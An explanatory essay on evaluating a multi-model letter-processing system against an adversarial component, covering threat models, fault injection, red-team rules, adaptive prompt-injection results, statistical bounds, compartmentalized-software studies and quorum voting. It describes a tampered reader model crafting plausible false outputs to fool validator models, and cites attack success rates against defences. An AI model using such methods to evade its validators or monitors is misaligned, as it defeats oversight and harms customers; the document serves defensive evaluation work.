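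Breaking X into parts lets different people check different parts. Suppose X consists of four assumptions, each with at most a 1 percent chance of failing: the message software sends everyone the same output, the reader cannot alter the letters, nobody has stolen the write credential, and no family B validator is adversarial. The chance that at least one fails is then at most 4 percent, even if the failures are related, so coverage is at least 0.96. The four estimates are still judgements, but a sceptic can dispute each one separately.

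### When the adversary is too strong

Broader assumptions have higher coverage, but Powell warns that they don't necessarily make a system more dependable. A system needs two units to survive one crash but four to survive one arbitrary fault, and four units have more ways to fail.

He compares the two designs for a ten-hour mission with units that last five years on average. If 99 percent of failures are crashes, his assumptions imply that the two-unit design fails on about 4.6 missions in a million and the four-unit design on about 0.3. If 99.99 percent are crashes, the two-unit design fails on about 0.1 in a million and is the better choice.

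For AI systems, the usual danger is that no useful design can pass the evaluation. If the reader could alter the letters before the family B validators saw them, no arrangement of validators would catch a false address, and the company would learn only that it must store the letters where the reader cannot change them. Once it does, the evaluator can leave the power to alter letters out of the threat model and count the chance that the storage fails against the coverage.

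A system can also survive a very strong adversary by doing nothing, since a system that never applies a change never applies a wrong one. In the 12 AgentCrypt scenarios based on real data thefts, the agents kept everything private but completed no task correctly. A safety claim therefore needs to be paired with a requirement that the system does its job, for example that it correctly handles 95 percent of ordinary letters.

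At a seminar session that Freiling and Armknecht describe, some security researchers admitted that people in their field often assume a weaker adversary than the worst case they claim to prefer. A weaker assumption is reasonable if the evaluator can say what prevents the stronger attack, or how likely that attack is.

### A threat model for the reader

The company might claim that if the revised system's reader is adversarial, the chance of any unrequested change in a month is at most 2 percent. The threat model would be as follows.

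| Item | What the evaluation assumes |
|---|---|
| Adversary | Someone who has tampered with the reader's weights, helped by an accomplice who posts letters |
| Control | Every output of the reader and the votes of the four family A validators |
| Actions | Any customer number, any item and up to 60 characters of new text, or no output; every recipient gets the same output |
| Knowledge | The quorum, all the prompts and which validators see the letter; no votes from family B, but the accomplice learns whether a change went through |
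| Goal | Any change not requested in the letter |
| Timing | Adversarial from the first day, with no limit on how long it behaves well first |
| Coordination | The reader, the accomplice and the family A validators follow one plan |
| Attempts | As many as it can make before the twentieth rejected proposal in a month |
| Choice of task | The reader picks which letters to attack, and the accomplice writes up to 50 a month |
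| Left out | Altered letters, a stolen write credential, an adversarial planner or family B validator, and faults in the code or message software |

Letting the adversary control the family A validators makes the test only slightly harder, since they would normally approve the reader's false output anyway. The safety claim then holds even if the reader and family A share a flaw. The planner is less obvious. An honest planner would usually copy the false address anyway, but an adversarial one could write its own text to the family B validators, so leaving it out significantly restricts the adversary.

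The limit on attempts determines how good the family B validators have to be. To keep the monthly risk at 2 percent over 20 attempts, each attempt must have no more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning even one of their three votes, even if it draws on what the accomplice has learned. If the code never suspended the reader and the reader could attack all 1,000 letters, that chance would have to be no more than about 1 in 50,000.

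## Running the test and measuring the result

Once the company has settled the threat model, it needs a stand-in for the adversarial reader. An evaluator can script the bad behaviour in advance, ask a red team to search for it, or try to prove that no possible output would cause harm. Scripts are easy to write and repeat, but they cover only the behaviour their author thought of. A red team can find attacks nobody anticipated, but it can't show that it has found the worst one. A proof covers every possible output, but only for a property the evaluator can state exactly.

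### Scripted faults

Fault injection means making a component misbehave on purpose to see how the rest of the system handles it. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes such a test by four sets: the faults injected, the workload that activates them, the readouts collected, and the measures calculated from them. The researchers tried the method on a four-computer prototype of Delta-4, a European design for fault-tolerant networks. The right-hand column shows how the company could apply the method to the reader.

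| Set | Delta-4 | Example system |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Chip pins on one computer's network controller forced to 0 or 1, up to three at a time | A changed house number, another customer's number, or the wrong item to change, with family A always approving |
| Workload | Two types of message traffic at varying levels | Old letters for which the correct change is known |
| Readouts | Whether the fault caused an error, whether the controller detected it, and whether the other computers kept working correctly | The reader's true and altered outputs, every vote, and the database before and after |
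| Measures | Share of errors tolerated, and time to detection | Share of altered outputs that reach the database |

The workload matters because a fault in a circuit that nothing uses has no effect. In one set of results, 93 percent of the injected faults caused an error. Arlat and colleagues left out the rest when they calculated the share of faults that the system tolerated, because those faults had not tested the safeguards.

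They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly ten weeks of machine time. An early version of the system tolerated 85 percent of errors, and 3.45 percent of errors knocked all three healthy computers off the network. The engineers used the failures to debug the software, and they also improved the hardware's self-checking. After these changes, the system failed to tolerate only 18 of 4,019 faults, a rate of 0.45 percent, with 95 percent confidence limits of 0.30 and 0.66 percent.

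Evaluators of language-model systems have to check that each fault they introduce took effect. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses software that intercepts messages between agents and drops, delays or corrupts them, then compares what arrived with what the sender wrote. The analysis excludes the runs that ended before the planned fault could occur. Messages in the fault-free runs pass through the same software unaltered, so the software cannot explain any difference between runs with and without faults.

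Zhou and colleagues also found that 20.7 percent of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When the fault had removed part of a message's content, the figure was 76.2 percent. Counting alarms would miss many failures, so the company should score each run by comparing the database with the known correct change.

Even a fault that takes effect can test different things in different runs. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) gave agents false information that they could check with their ordinary tools. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it, but the evidence came before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those runs. In the example, a family B validator that has to use a tool to open the letter might sometimes vote without opening it. Those runs show that the software should require it to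 open the letter, but they don't measure how well it compares a letter with a proposal.

A run also has to last long enough. Arlat and colleagues point out that an error may stay hidden past the end of an experiment and cause a failure later. If an accomplice's letter asks the company to add a note to a customer record, the planner may read that note weeks afterwards, so the test should include later letters about the same customer.

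The biggest weakness of scripts is their choice of faults. Arlat and colleagues recommend sampling faults and workloads from those expected in real use, which gives a good estimate for accidental faults. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes tests that flip two bits in one randomly chosen model weight, which also give a good estimate for accidental faults. But an adversary that could recreate the conditions behind the 18 Delta-4 failures would do so every time, so the 0.45 percent figure would mean very little.

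Giving a model malicious instructions makes it more like a real adversary. *TAMAS* (2025) describes attacks that change only one agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any task. One kind of compromised agent produces contradictory or nonsensical output, which *TAMAS* describes as easier to detect than persuasion. A reader that outputs nonsense would be a poor test of the family B validators, since the danger is a plausible false address.

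### Rules for the red team

The company should finish the design before the red team starts. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) model this in *MaMa* as a game in which a designer commits to a system, and an attacker who can see it then chooses which agent to take over and what to make it do. They tested systems that already had two common safeguards: limits on each agent's tools and filters on tool use. With 25 attempts per system, the attacker lowered a travel-planning system's average safety score from 4.89 to 1.66 on a scale from 1 to 5.

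Fixing a vulnerability that the red team finds changes the design. Rerunning the old attacks would show whether the fix stops them, but the red team also needs time to look for ways around it.

During the measured runs, the red team should know exactly what the adversary knows under the threat model, so it should not see family B's votes. Before those runs, it should be allowed to rent the same models and practise on a copy of the system where it can see every vote, because a real attacker could do the same. The red team should also write the reader's outputs itself, because a well-behaved model might refuse to act as the adversary, and that refusal could be mistaken for the safeguards working.

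The company then needs to record how many people took part, for how long, with which models and with how many practice attempts. Repetition alone can change the result. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent on five malicious tasks, such as sending a stranger the user's login code. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average attack success rate (the share of runs in which the attacker achieves its goal) rose from 57 to 80 percent when the attacker had 25 tries at each task. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, because an average gives a harmless email and a mass theft of files equal weight.

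The test also needs rules for scoring. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that models used as judges can be fooled, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. The company doesn't need a model judge, because it knows what each test letter requests and can use a short program to compare that with the database.

Technical failures need to be counted separately. If a validator times out during an attack and the proposal lacks a fifth approval, the database stays correct, but the safeguards have not really been tested. *PACE* (2026) reports the rate of such failures separately and removes any result from the main table if that rate exceeds 5 percent.

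### Why the attacker must be able to adapt

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues tried such attacks on 12 published defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. Against one defence, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, while an automated search that kept revising its attempts succeeded 96 percent of the time.

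Other tests have found the same pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time against defences that stopped most fixed attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks against one model on some tasks and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest older attack.

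These experiments concern outsiders who plant text for a model to read, so they don't directly measure what a compromised component can do. But the adversarial reader must also use text to get past the family B validators, and it has the advantage of a trusted place in the system. There is little reason to expect a fixed list of false addresses to be a better guide to its abilities.

The red team should include human attackers as well as automated ones. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded on 69 percent of a selected set of cases, while human competitors collectively succeeded on all of them. That was in 2025, and automated attackers have probably improved since. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a larger competition, with more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in which every model failed at least once.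 Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A red team that can't practise on the real validators should therefore practise on more robust ones.

Adaptive attackers do not always succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine defences meant to stop a model revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The company can't simply replace its validators with such a filter, because a program can look for a known secret much more easily than it can decide whether a letter says 8 or 18.

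### Proof over every possible output

For ordinary code, an evaluator can sometimes skip the search. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a proof of what the surrounding software will prevent even if the language model is an adversary that may output anything. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses induction, which in the example would prove that every change in the database has five recorded approvals. This rule holds at the start, when the code has made no changes. If it holds after some number of changes, it also holds after the next one, because the code rejects any proposal with fewer than five approvals. The rule therefore always holds, whatever the models output. The proof assumes every change goes through the code, so the forgotten maintenance script would invalidate it.

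The company can prove similar things about the 60-character limit and the rule that every recipient gets the same output. It cannot prove in this way that H never happens, because no formal rule defines what a handwritten letter requests. A model could translate each letter into a formal rule, but a proof based on a wrong translation would give false assurance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that such translations usually have the right form but often have the wrong meaning.

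Trying every output is no easier, because the reader can fill a 60-character field in more than 10¹¹⁸ ways using the 95 printable characters. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a method for bounding the probability that a model's response to a given prompt has some property. The bound accounts for rare responses that sampling would miss. The method could bound the chance that a family B validator approves one proposal for one letter. But it requires the model's weights, which a company that rents its models may not have, and a tester would have to repeat the calculation for each of the reader's possible outputs.

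A narrower interface gives an evaluator less to test. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) protects a planner from malicious agents by making an agent that fails at a task choose its reasons from a fixed list. The list has 12 reasons an agent can report, which makes 4,095 possible combinations, few enough that an evaluator could try them all. Agents that claim success can still return free text, and most of the remaining attacks got through that way.

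A proof also applies to a description of a system, and the software that runs may not match that description. In *Fault Injection for Formal Testing of Fault Tolerance* (1996), Avresky, Arlat and colleagues injected faults into a Delta-4 protocol that others had already formally verified, and found two flaws in how it handled faults. The company should still test the counting code after proving it correct.

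### Comparison runs

A harm rate is hard to interpret on its own. If the red team never gets a false address into the database, the safeguards may be strong, the attacks may be weak, or the system may be rejecting almost everything. To tell these apart, the company should run the system with an honest reader and an adversarial one, each with and without the safeguards. In the runs without safeguards, the validators don't vote and the code applies every proposal.

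| Reader | Safeguards | What the run measures | A result that would spoil the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Full | Accidental harm and useful work | More accidental harm than the claim allows |
| Honest | None | Useful work before the safeguards reduce it | The system handles few letters correctly even without a vote |
| Adversarial | None | The strength of the attacks | Most attacks fail with nothing to stop them |
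| Adversarial | Full | The harm rate in the claim | Technical failures stop many of the attacks |

The honest run alone could refute the company's claim. The original system made two wrong changes when it processed 10,000 old letters. At that rate and 1,000 letters a month, about 18 percent of months would include a wrong change even without an attack, and the claim allows only 2 percent. Both errors were unrequested changes to a billing address, so the company could have the code reject any proposal that changes an item the reader didn't name, and then run the comparison again.

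All four runs should use the same letters, so that a batch of easy letters can't make one arrangement look better. The runs also need repeating, because a model may give different answers to the same input. The hardware-fault experiments, for example, ran each of 218 tasks 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one.

Nöther and colleagues compared the five worst of 25 attacked runs with the five worst of 25 clean runs. Comparing the worst attacked runs with an average clean run would be unfair, since even an honest system has some bad runs.

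The company also has to report how much useful work the system still does alongside the harm rate, since it can always lower the harm rate by approving less. If it raised the quorum from five to seven, an adversarial reader would need to fool all three family B validators instead of one. But if each of the seven validators wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound proposals, independently of the others, the system would approve only 0.98⁷, or 87 percent, of them, compared with more than 99.9 percent under a quorum of five. The stricter system would probably do better against the red team but miss the company's requirement to handle 95 percent of ordinary letters correctly.

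Mallick and colleagues report both figures for Kaer and for ControlValve, an earlier defence. They also report the share of attacks blocked for Magentic-One, an undefended system. They repeated the tests with two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra.

| System | Attacks blocked (Sol) | Attacks blocked (Terra) | Tasks completed with honest agents (Sol) | Tasks completed with honest agents (Terra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
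| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% | Not listed here | Not listed here |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% | 54.3% | 34.3% |
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% | 64.3% | 65.7% |

ControlValve blocked more attacks with Terra than with Sol, but it also completed far fewer ordinary tasks with Terra, so some attacks may have failed because the system was getting less done. Kaer did better than ControlValve on both measures with both models. With Sol, 35 percent of attacks failed even without a defence, so Kaer's safeguards can't account for all of the 92.3 percent it blocked.

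### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the adversarial reader causes no harm in n independent runs. If the true harm rate per run is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs with no harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
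| 20 | 14% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five clean runs are therefore very weak evidence of safety. A system that fails 45 percent of the time would pass all five about one time in 20. The upper bound is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also applies when there are failures. For large n, the upper bound is close to 3/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that with no failures the lower bound is always zero, so a clean result never rules out perfect safety.

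The company's claim is about a month, so it makes sense for each run to simulate one month. A run ends when the reader succeeds, the code suspends the reader, or the letters run out. To support a limit of 2 percent, the company needs 150 simulated months without an unrequested change. At 1,000 letters a month and nine models per letter, that requires up to 1.35 million model calls.

Counting attempts instead of campaigns can badly overstate the evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that an expert who sends 100 probes, each informed by the last, has run one trial. If a red team makes 3,000 attempts in a single campaign and they all fail, treating the attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the success rate, while treating the campaign as one trial gives an upper bound of 95 percent.

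The red team should finish learning before the test begins. It can practise for weeks, choose its best strategy and then use that strategy in 150 months, each with new letters and no memory carried over from the others. The strategy may still react to what happens within a month. Separating practice from the test prevents the red team from reporting a high success rate for an attack that worked only by luck on the practice letters.

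If the reader succeeds in one month out of 150, the upper bound rises to 3.1 percent and the claim fails the test. The company can't then keep adding months until the figure looks better. It could have planned from the start to test 236 months and allow one success, which also gives a bound of 2 percent.

Reusing letters also weakens the evidence. If the validators read a letter correctly once, they will probably do so again, so repeat runs add less information. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per letter and ρ is the correlation between their results. For 300 clean runs made from 30 letters used ten times each, with ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 158 independent runs. The upper bound is then roughly 1.9 percent instead of 1 percent. If every repeat gave the same result,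 the 300 runs would be equivalent to only 30.

### The attacks nobody tried

Three hundred clean runs put an upper bound of 1 percent on the success rate of the strategy used in those runs, but the safety claim covers the most harmful behaviour that the threat model allows. In CAISI's experiment, repeating the strongest older attack a million times would have measured its 11 percent success rate very precisely without revealing that a better attack would succeed 81 percent of the time.

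Testing more strategies provides evidence only about those strategies. To bound the success rate of each of ten strategies at 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence that all ten bounds hold, the company would need 528 clean runs per strategy, and an untested eleventh could still work every time. Kaur makes the same point about test inputs in general: a clean result on one distribution of inputs does not limit the harm rate under another unless there is some reason to think the two are alike.

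An attacker may also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) describes attacking a defended model with software designed to improve its attacks by learning from their results. The software received no signal distinguishing better attacks from worse ones, so it never improved. The paper does not count this failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

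The company can check for this problem with a positive control, a test on a system known to have a flaw. It could secretly prepare a copy of the system whose family B validators accept any address that includes a certain phrase, and see whether the red team finds the weakness. It also needs to know how often the red team breaks acceptably safe systems, since even those may fail occasionally.

Suppose the red team breaks 90 percent of flawed systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones, and that before testing, the company's system is judged equally likely to be either. If one campaign fails to break the system, the chance that it is flawed falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. If the red team instead broke 85 percent of acceptable systems, the same failed campaign would lower that chance only to 40 percent. Both figures assume that the real flaw is about as hard to find as the planted one, and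 the company cannot test this assumption for a flaw it doesn't know about.

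## What tests of compartmentalized software have found

Programmers have divided ordinary software into compartments for more than 20 years, and researchers have tested what a hostile compartment can do to the rest of a program. Isolation has contained real attacks, but it has also turned thousands of routine function calls into points where an attacker could escape a compartment.

### The case for isolation

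OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely, used to keep full administrator privileges throughout a session, so a single bug could give a stranger control of the machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman describe how they split the program into two processes. An unprivileged process handles all network communication and cannot access the computer's files until the user has logged in. A second process, the monitor, keeps the privileges and carries out a short list of operations on request.

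The monitor tracks how far the login has progressed. At the start it accepts only two types of request, and it shuts down if it receives a request that the current stage doesn't allow. The unprivileged process can ask the monitor whether a password is correct or ask it for a signature, but it can't read the password database or the private key.

Splitting OpenSSH into privileged and unprivileged parts left about two thirds of its code running without privileges. If bugs are spread evenly through the code, two thirds of them can no longer give an attacker extra privileges. The split required changing about 2 percent of the existing lines and adding some 3,000 new ones, and it did not noticeably slow logins.

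Provos and colleagues then examined five serious bugs and concluded that the split contains all of them. One was in a third-party compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. They built the new version before some of the bugs were known, so they can't have designed it around those. Their conclusion is still an argument about what attackers would have achieved, and it depends on the monitor having no exploitable bug of its own.

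The compartmentalization survey *SoK* reports that sandboxes in OpenSSH and in slaacd, a network configuration program, mitigated flaws that would have let attackers run their own code. It also reports similar cases for the web server Nginx and for browsers that keep different websites in separate processes.

How much a compartment protects depends on what is inside it. A browser's renderer turns a web page's content into what the user sees. Browsers run it in a sandbox so that an attacker who takes it over can't install malware. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* that this attacker still controls the website the user is visiting. If that site is the user's email, the attacker can read it, send messages and reset the user's passwords for other accounts.

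Few programs have compartments. The survey found them in at most 56 of 1,520 widely installed packages for the Debian operating system. Programmers had drawn nearly all the boundaries by hand, and most of these programs had only two or three compartments.

*SoK* also found that programmers who deploy compartments pay close attention to interfaces, while most researchers leave interface safety out and concentrate on speed. OpenSSH, for example, checks every object that crosses an interface, and Nginx lets almost nothing flow back from its untrusted part. Both programs have still had interface flaws, as have Firefox and Chrome. *SoK* predicts that such flaws will be "the main vulnerabilities of tomorrow" if compartments become common.

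### Confused deputies

Most of these flaws are confused deputy problems, in which someone tricks a component into misusing its legitimate authority. In the example system, this happens when a false output from the reader leads the counting code to write the wrong address.

An example from cryptography shows how little an attacker may need. Several research projects have proposed putting the secret keys of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in a safebox. The rest of the program can't read the keys and can use them only by calling functions inside the safebox. The caller gives one of these functions three memory locations: those of the data to encrypt, the key to use, and the result.

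An attacker who controls the rest of the program gives the encryption function the location of the secret key as the data and the location of a value he already knows as the key. The function encrypts the secret key with the known value and returns the result, which the attacker decrypts. He gets the secret key without reading the safebox's memory himself, because the function reads it for him.

Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, found this attack with a tool called ConfFuzz. They wanted to know how common such weaknesses would be if programmers divided existing software without redesigning its interfaces.

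### How ConfFuzz works

ConfFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software malformed data to see whether it fails. It attacks across a boundary inside a program where somebody might put a compartment, such as the one between an image editor and its PNG library, whereas most fuzzers attack from outside. It assumes that the attacker completely controls one side of the boundary and that the isolation itself works, so the attacker can reach the other side only through the interface.

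The tool intercepts each call across the boundary and may alter the arguments, the returned values or any memory the two sides share. It might replace a memory address with an invalid one, or a length with the largest number the computer can store. In a sandbox test, the hostile side is a library that the program calls, and in a safebox test, it is the program calling a protected library.

ConfFuzz compares each crash with earlier ones and discards cases in which the hostile side only crashed itself. It tries to reproduce the rest, then removes alterations one at a time until it has the smallest set that still causes the crash. Finally, it changes the altered value slightly. If the memory address involved in the crash moves by the same amount, an attacker could probably choose which address the victim reads or writes.

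ConfFuzz begins by altering data aggressively. A program that crashes on the first bad value never reaches its later code, so once new crashes become rare, ConfFuzz leaves most of the early calls unaltered.

Lefeuvre and colleagues used it on 25 applications in 39 scenarios: 31 sandboxes and eight safeboxes. They identified 629 distinct bugs from 15,371 crashes, with 379 of the bugs in the sandbox tests and 250 in the safebox tests. They found bugs in all but three scenarios.

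### Which interfaces did badly

Lefeuvre and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.1 in absolute value) between the number of functions at an interface and the number of bugs there. In some cases, an interface with more functions had fewer bugs.

| Program and boundary | Functions tested | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|
| GPG, encryption library | 15 of 95 | 105 |
| Apache web server, add-on module | 1 of 1 | 71 |
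| ImageMagick, PNG library | 17 of 77 | 44 |
| ImageMagick, TIFF library | 13 of 43 | 14 |
| Okular, PDF library | 24 of 379 | 9 |
| libxml2, functions for writing files | 47 of 47 | 0 |

The complexity of the objects that cross the boundary matters more. A handful of these objects often account for most of an interface's bugs.

The Apache module's interface has only one function, but each call passes a record of the current web request with more than 75 fields. Over 60 percent of these fields are pointers (memory addresses), and many lead to further records about the connection, the server and its memory. Apache exposes all this data so that any module can work quickly and do almost anything. Most modules need only a little of it, but a hostile module can corrupt all of it.

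One Apache module uses an ordinary library to convert text to web pages, so a programmer could put the boundary around the whole module or around the library alone. The library has four functions to the module's one, but it has no access to Apache's internal state, and moving the boundary there reduced the number of bugs by a factor of 5.5. Across the whole study, modules made up only five of the 39 scenarios but accounted for more than half of the bugs that let an attacker cause an improper read.

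In all three clean scenarios, data went only one way. In one of them, the login program su sends messages to a logging library and uses nothing that comes back. A hostile library can still falsify the log, but it cannot send su a bad value. Lefeuvre and colleagues checked these interfaces by hand and confirmed that no such bug was possible, which is much better evidence than a fuzzer finding nothing.

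Bad data also passed through one component and crashed another. In about a third of the sandbox scenarios, the hostile library crashed more than one component, although very few of the libraries were called by more than one. The download program curl, for example, uses one library to handle web traffic and another to encrypt it, and the two never communicate directly. The hostile web library gave curl a false location and length for some data, and curl passed them to the encryption library, which crashed.

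The encryption library received those values from curl, which would normally be a trusted source. Checking the data as soon as they enter curl may not be enough. The component that first receives a value may lack the information needed to tell whether it is valid for the component that finally uses it, so the checks have to be designed for the system as a whole.

About 42 percent of the crashes needed more than one alteration. Often the hostile compartment corrupted an object and also reported an error, which sent the victim into error-handling code that used the corrupted object without checking it. A test that injects one fault at a time would miss these bugs.

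### How much the 629 bugs prove

Some of the 629 crashes would only let an attacker stop the program, and Lefeuvre and colleagues call them potential vulnerabilities. One bug in Nginx, which had gone unnoticed for a decade, lets a hijacked worker process make the privileged master process write to memory. It can only write where the existing bytes match the worker's process number, so the bug is of little use to an attacker.

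Others are much more serious. More than three quarters of the scenarios had at least one bug that caused an improper write, and in all eight safebox scenarios an attacker could read memory at any address they chose, which defeats the purpose of a safebox. Another decade-old bug, in the administrator tool sudo, didn't need a hostile component. Anyone could trigger it by typing a password shorter than eight characters.

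Programmers wrote nearly all of this software on the assumption that its parts could trust one another, so it's not surprising that the parts fail when one turns hostile. The count is therefore weak evidence about software whose programmers expected an attack from inside. But designers of compartmentalization tools had themselves proposed 16 of the 39 scenarios as uses for their tools, and only two of the 12 tools involved offered any protection for interfaces.

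The count is too low in other respects. The tests reached only 6 percent of the functions in Okular's PDF library, and ConfFuzz doesn't look for leaked secrets or for data that changes between a check and its use. Most importantly, it detects only crashes, so it would miss a hostile image library that returned a valid image of the wrong thing.

### Repairs and what they leave open

Firefox's developers have one of the more thorough fixes, a programming framework called RLBox. Narayan and colleagues built it after they tried to sandbox Firefox's libraries by hand and made numerous mistakes, many of which they discovered only by using the framework.

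RLBox labels every value from a sandboxed library as "tainted". Anything the program calculates from a tainted value is also tainted, and the compiler rejects code that uses a tainted value to make a decision. To remove the label, a programmer has to write a validator, a short function that checks the value. RLBox does many other checks automatically, such as confirming that a memory location supplied by the library lies inside the sandbox.

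When Firefox decodes a JPEG image, the library reports which row it has reached, and Firefox uses that number to decide where in memory to put the next row. A row number larger than the image's height would make Firefox write outside the memory meant for the image, so a validator checks the number against the height. The library could still change the number in shared memory just after the check, so RLBox also provides ways to copy a value or detect that it has changed.

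For six libraries, RLBox found 100 places that needed a validator, and programmers covered them with 35 different validators, typically two to four lines long. Converting a library took a little over two days on average. Pages loaded 3 percent more slowly with one isolation method and 13 percent with another.

One of the 39 scenarios tested ConfFuzz on a system with known flaws, something like the positive control described earlier. It used a library that Narayan and colleagues had already secured with the RLBox framework. On the unprotected version, ConfFuzz found every interface bug that RLBox addresses, plus one caused by a difference between versions of the library.

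RLBox can force a programmer to write a validator but can't check whether it is correct. Narayan and colleagues assume that the validators are correct, and say that writing them was the hardest part because it requires understanding what each value means. They also accept that data may still change after it is checked in some cases.

RLBox also doesn't ensure that the library's output is correct. An attacker who takes over an image library can still change how images look. Firefox can accept the decoded pixels without a check because no pixel value can harm the program that displays it. That level of protection is reasonable for a browser, but for the company in the example, the equivalent of a wrong picture is a wrong address, which is the harm it wants to prevent.

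A repair can also depend on untested settings. Firefox now sandboxes six libraries, a different set from the original experiment, and Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing* warns about builds that turn the sandbox off. Some libraries store the location of a Firefox function in a global variable. Each sandboxed copy of a library has its own variable, but when the sandbox is off, all copies share one, and a change to the code could cause one copy's requests to reach another's data. Only a harmless version of this problem has occurred in Firefox so far, but Firefox's automated tests don't cover the builds in which a harmful one would appear.

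Individual bugs are also awkward to fix. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (Hu, Sun and Olivier, 2026) gives an example from the video program FFmpeg, which gets the location of some text from a library and reads whatever is there. A hostile library can crash FFmpeg by returning an empty location. The obvious patch, rejecting empty locations, is not enough because the library can instead return a location in memory that doesn't exist. A complete repair has to check that the location is valid and that the text has an end.

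Hu and colleagues are building a system in which a language model proposes a patch and ConfFuzz attacks the result. This repeats until the attacks fail or the system gives up and writes a report for a human. They argue that current models do this poorly without help because the models have learned mostly from software with no internal boundaries. The project is at an early stage and has results for one sample bug.

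Some interfaces have to be redesigned, not just patched. To stop the attack on OpenSSL's keys, the encryption function would have to keep a record of where the valid keys are in memory and reject any request whose input or output overlaps them. It can't do this as designed because it stores no state between calls.

### What might carry over to models that exchange text

None of these tests used a language model as a component, so any lesson for models that exchange text is an inference. The confused deputy problem is probably the safest lesson to apply, because it depends on who has authority over what and not on how computers manage memory. If anything, a model should be easier to confuse than a C program, because ordinary sentences can mislead it, while a C program usually needs malformed data to go wrong.

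The finding about size also seems likely to hold. The reader has only three output fields, but one accepts 60 characters of free text, which both the planner and the family B validators interpret. A validator's vote can only be "approve" or "reject", and ordinary code can refuse anything else. Seven validators sending votes to the code probably add less risk at the interface than one reader sending an address to the planner, although a hostile validator can still send a false vote.

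Exposed internal state has a less exact equivalent, which might be a model that can see or edit another model's notes, conversation history or long-term memory. The company would do well to avoid giving a model this access when it doesn't need it. But extra information can help a model catch an error as well as mislead it. Most Apache modules had no use for the additional fields they received, whereas the family B validators need the letter.

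One-way interfaces should be as valuable for models as for libraries. Suppose the company added a model that writes a summary of each approved change for an archive. If no other component read the archive, an attacker could take over that model completely without causing an unrequested change. That protection would end once the company let the planner read the archive.

The company should also assume that a false output can reach components the reader never contacts, as happened in curl. Before the planner receives the customer number and the item to change, the code can check that the number exists and that the item is on a fixed list. It can't check this way whether the customer lives at 18 Quay Street.

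The red team should try combinations of actions as well as single lies. Suppose the company had a separate procedure for letters that the reader marks as illegible, with fewer validators or a simpler prompt. A hostile reader could mark a clear letter as illegible and then supply a false address, even if each step might achieve nothing alone. In any kind of system, it is easy to forget a safeguard in error handling.

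ConfFuzz's method of detecting failures transfers badly to the company's system. It detects them reliably and without extra work because the victim crashes. A wrong address doesn't cause a crash, so the company can automatically score only attacks on letters for which it already knows the correct change.

The other is the taint label. In a C++ program, RLBox can track a tainted value through each calculation and leave unrelated values untainted. Once a planner model has read a tainted address, any word of its proposal might depend on that address, so the same rule would taint the whole proposal. The seven validator models in the example would then have to validate it. RLBox's validators are a few lines of code that give the same answer every time. A validator model may approve a false address that it rejected earlier, or be persuaded by the text, so the company can't assume its validators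 are correct and has to measure how often they fail.

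## Voting among several models when some are adversarial

A false address reaches the database only if at least five of the seven validators approve it. The protection this gives depends on how many validators are adversarial and how many of the others make the same mistake. Researchers have understood the problem of adversarial validators since 1980. Shared mistakes are harder to measure and probably matter more for language models.

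### Where the one-third limit comes from

Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in 1980 that participants who exchange messages are guaranteed to agree only if fewer than a third of them are Byzantine. In 1982 they restated the result as the Byzantine generals problem. Counting how many members any two quorums must share is a shorter way to derive the same limit.

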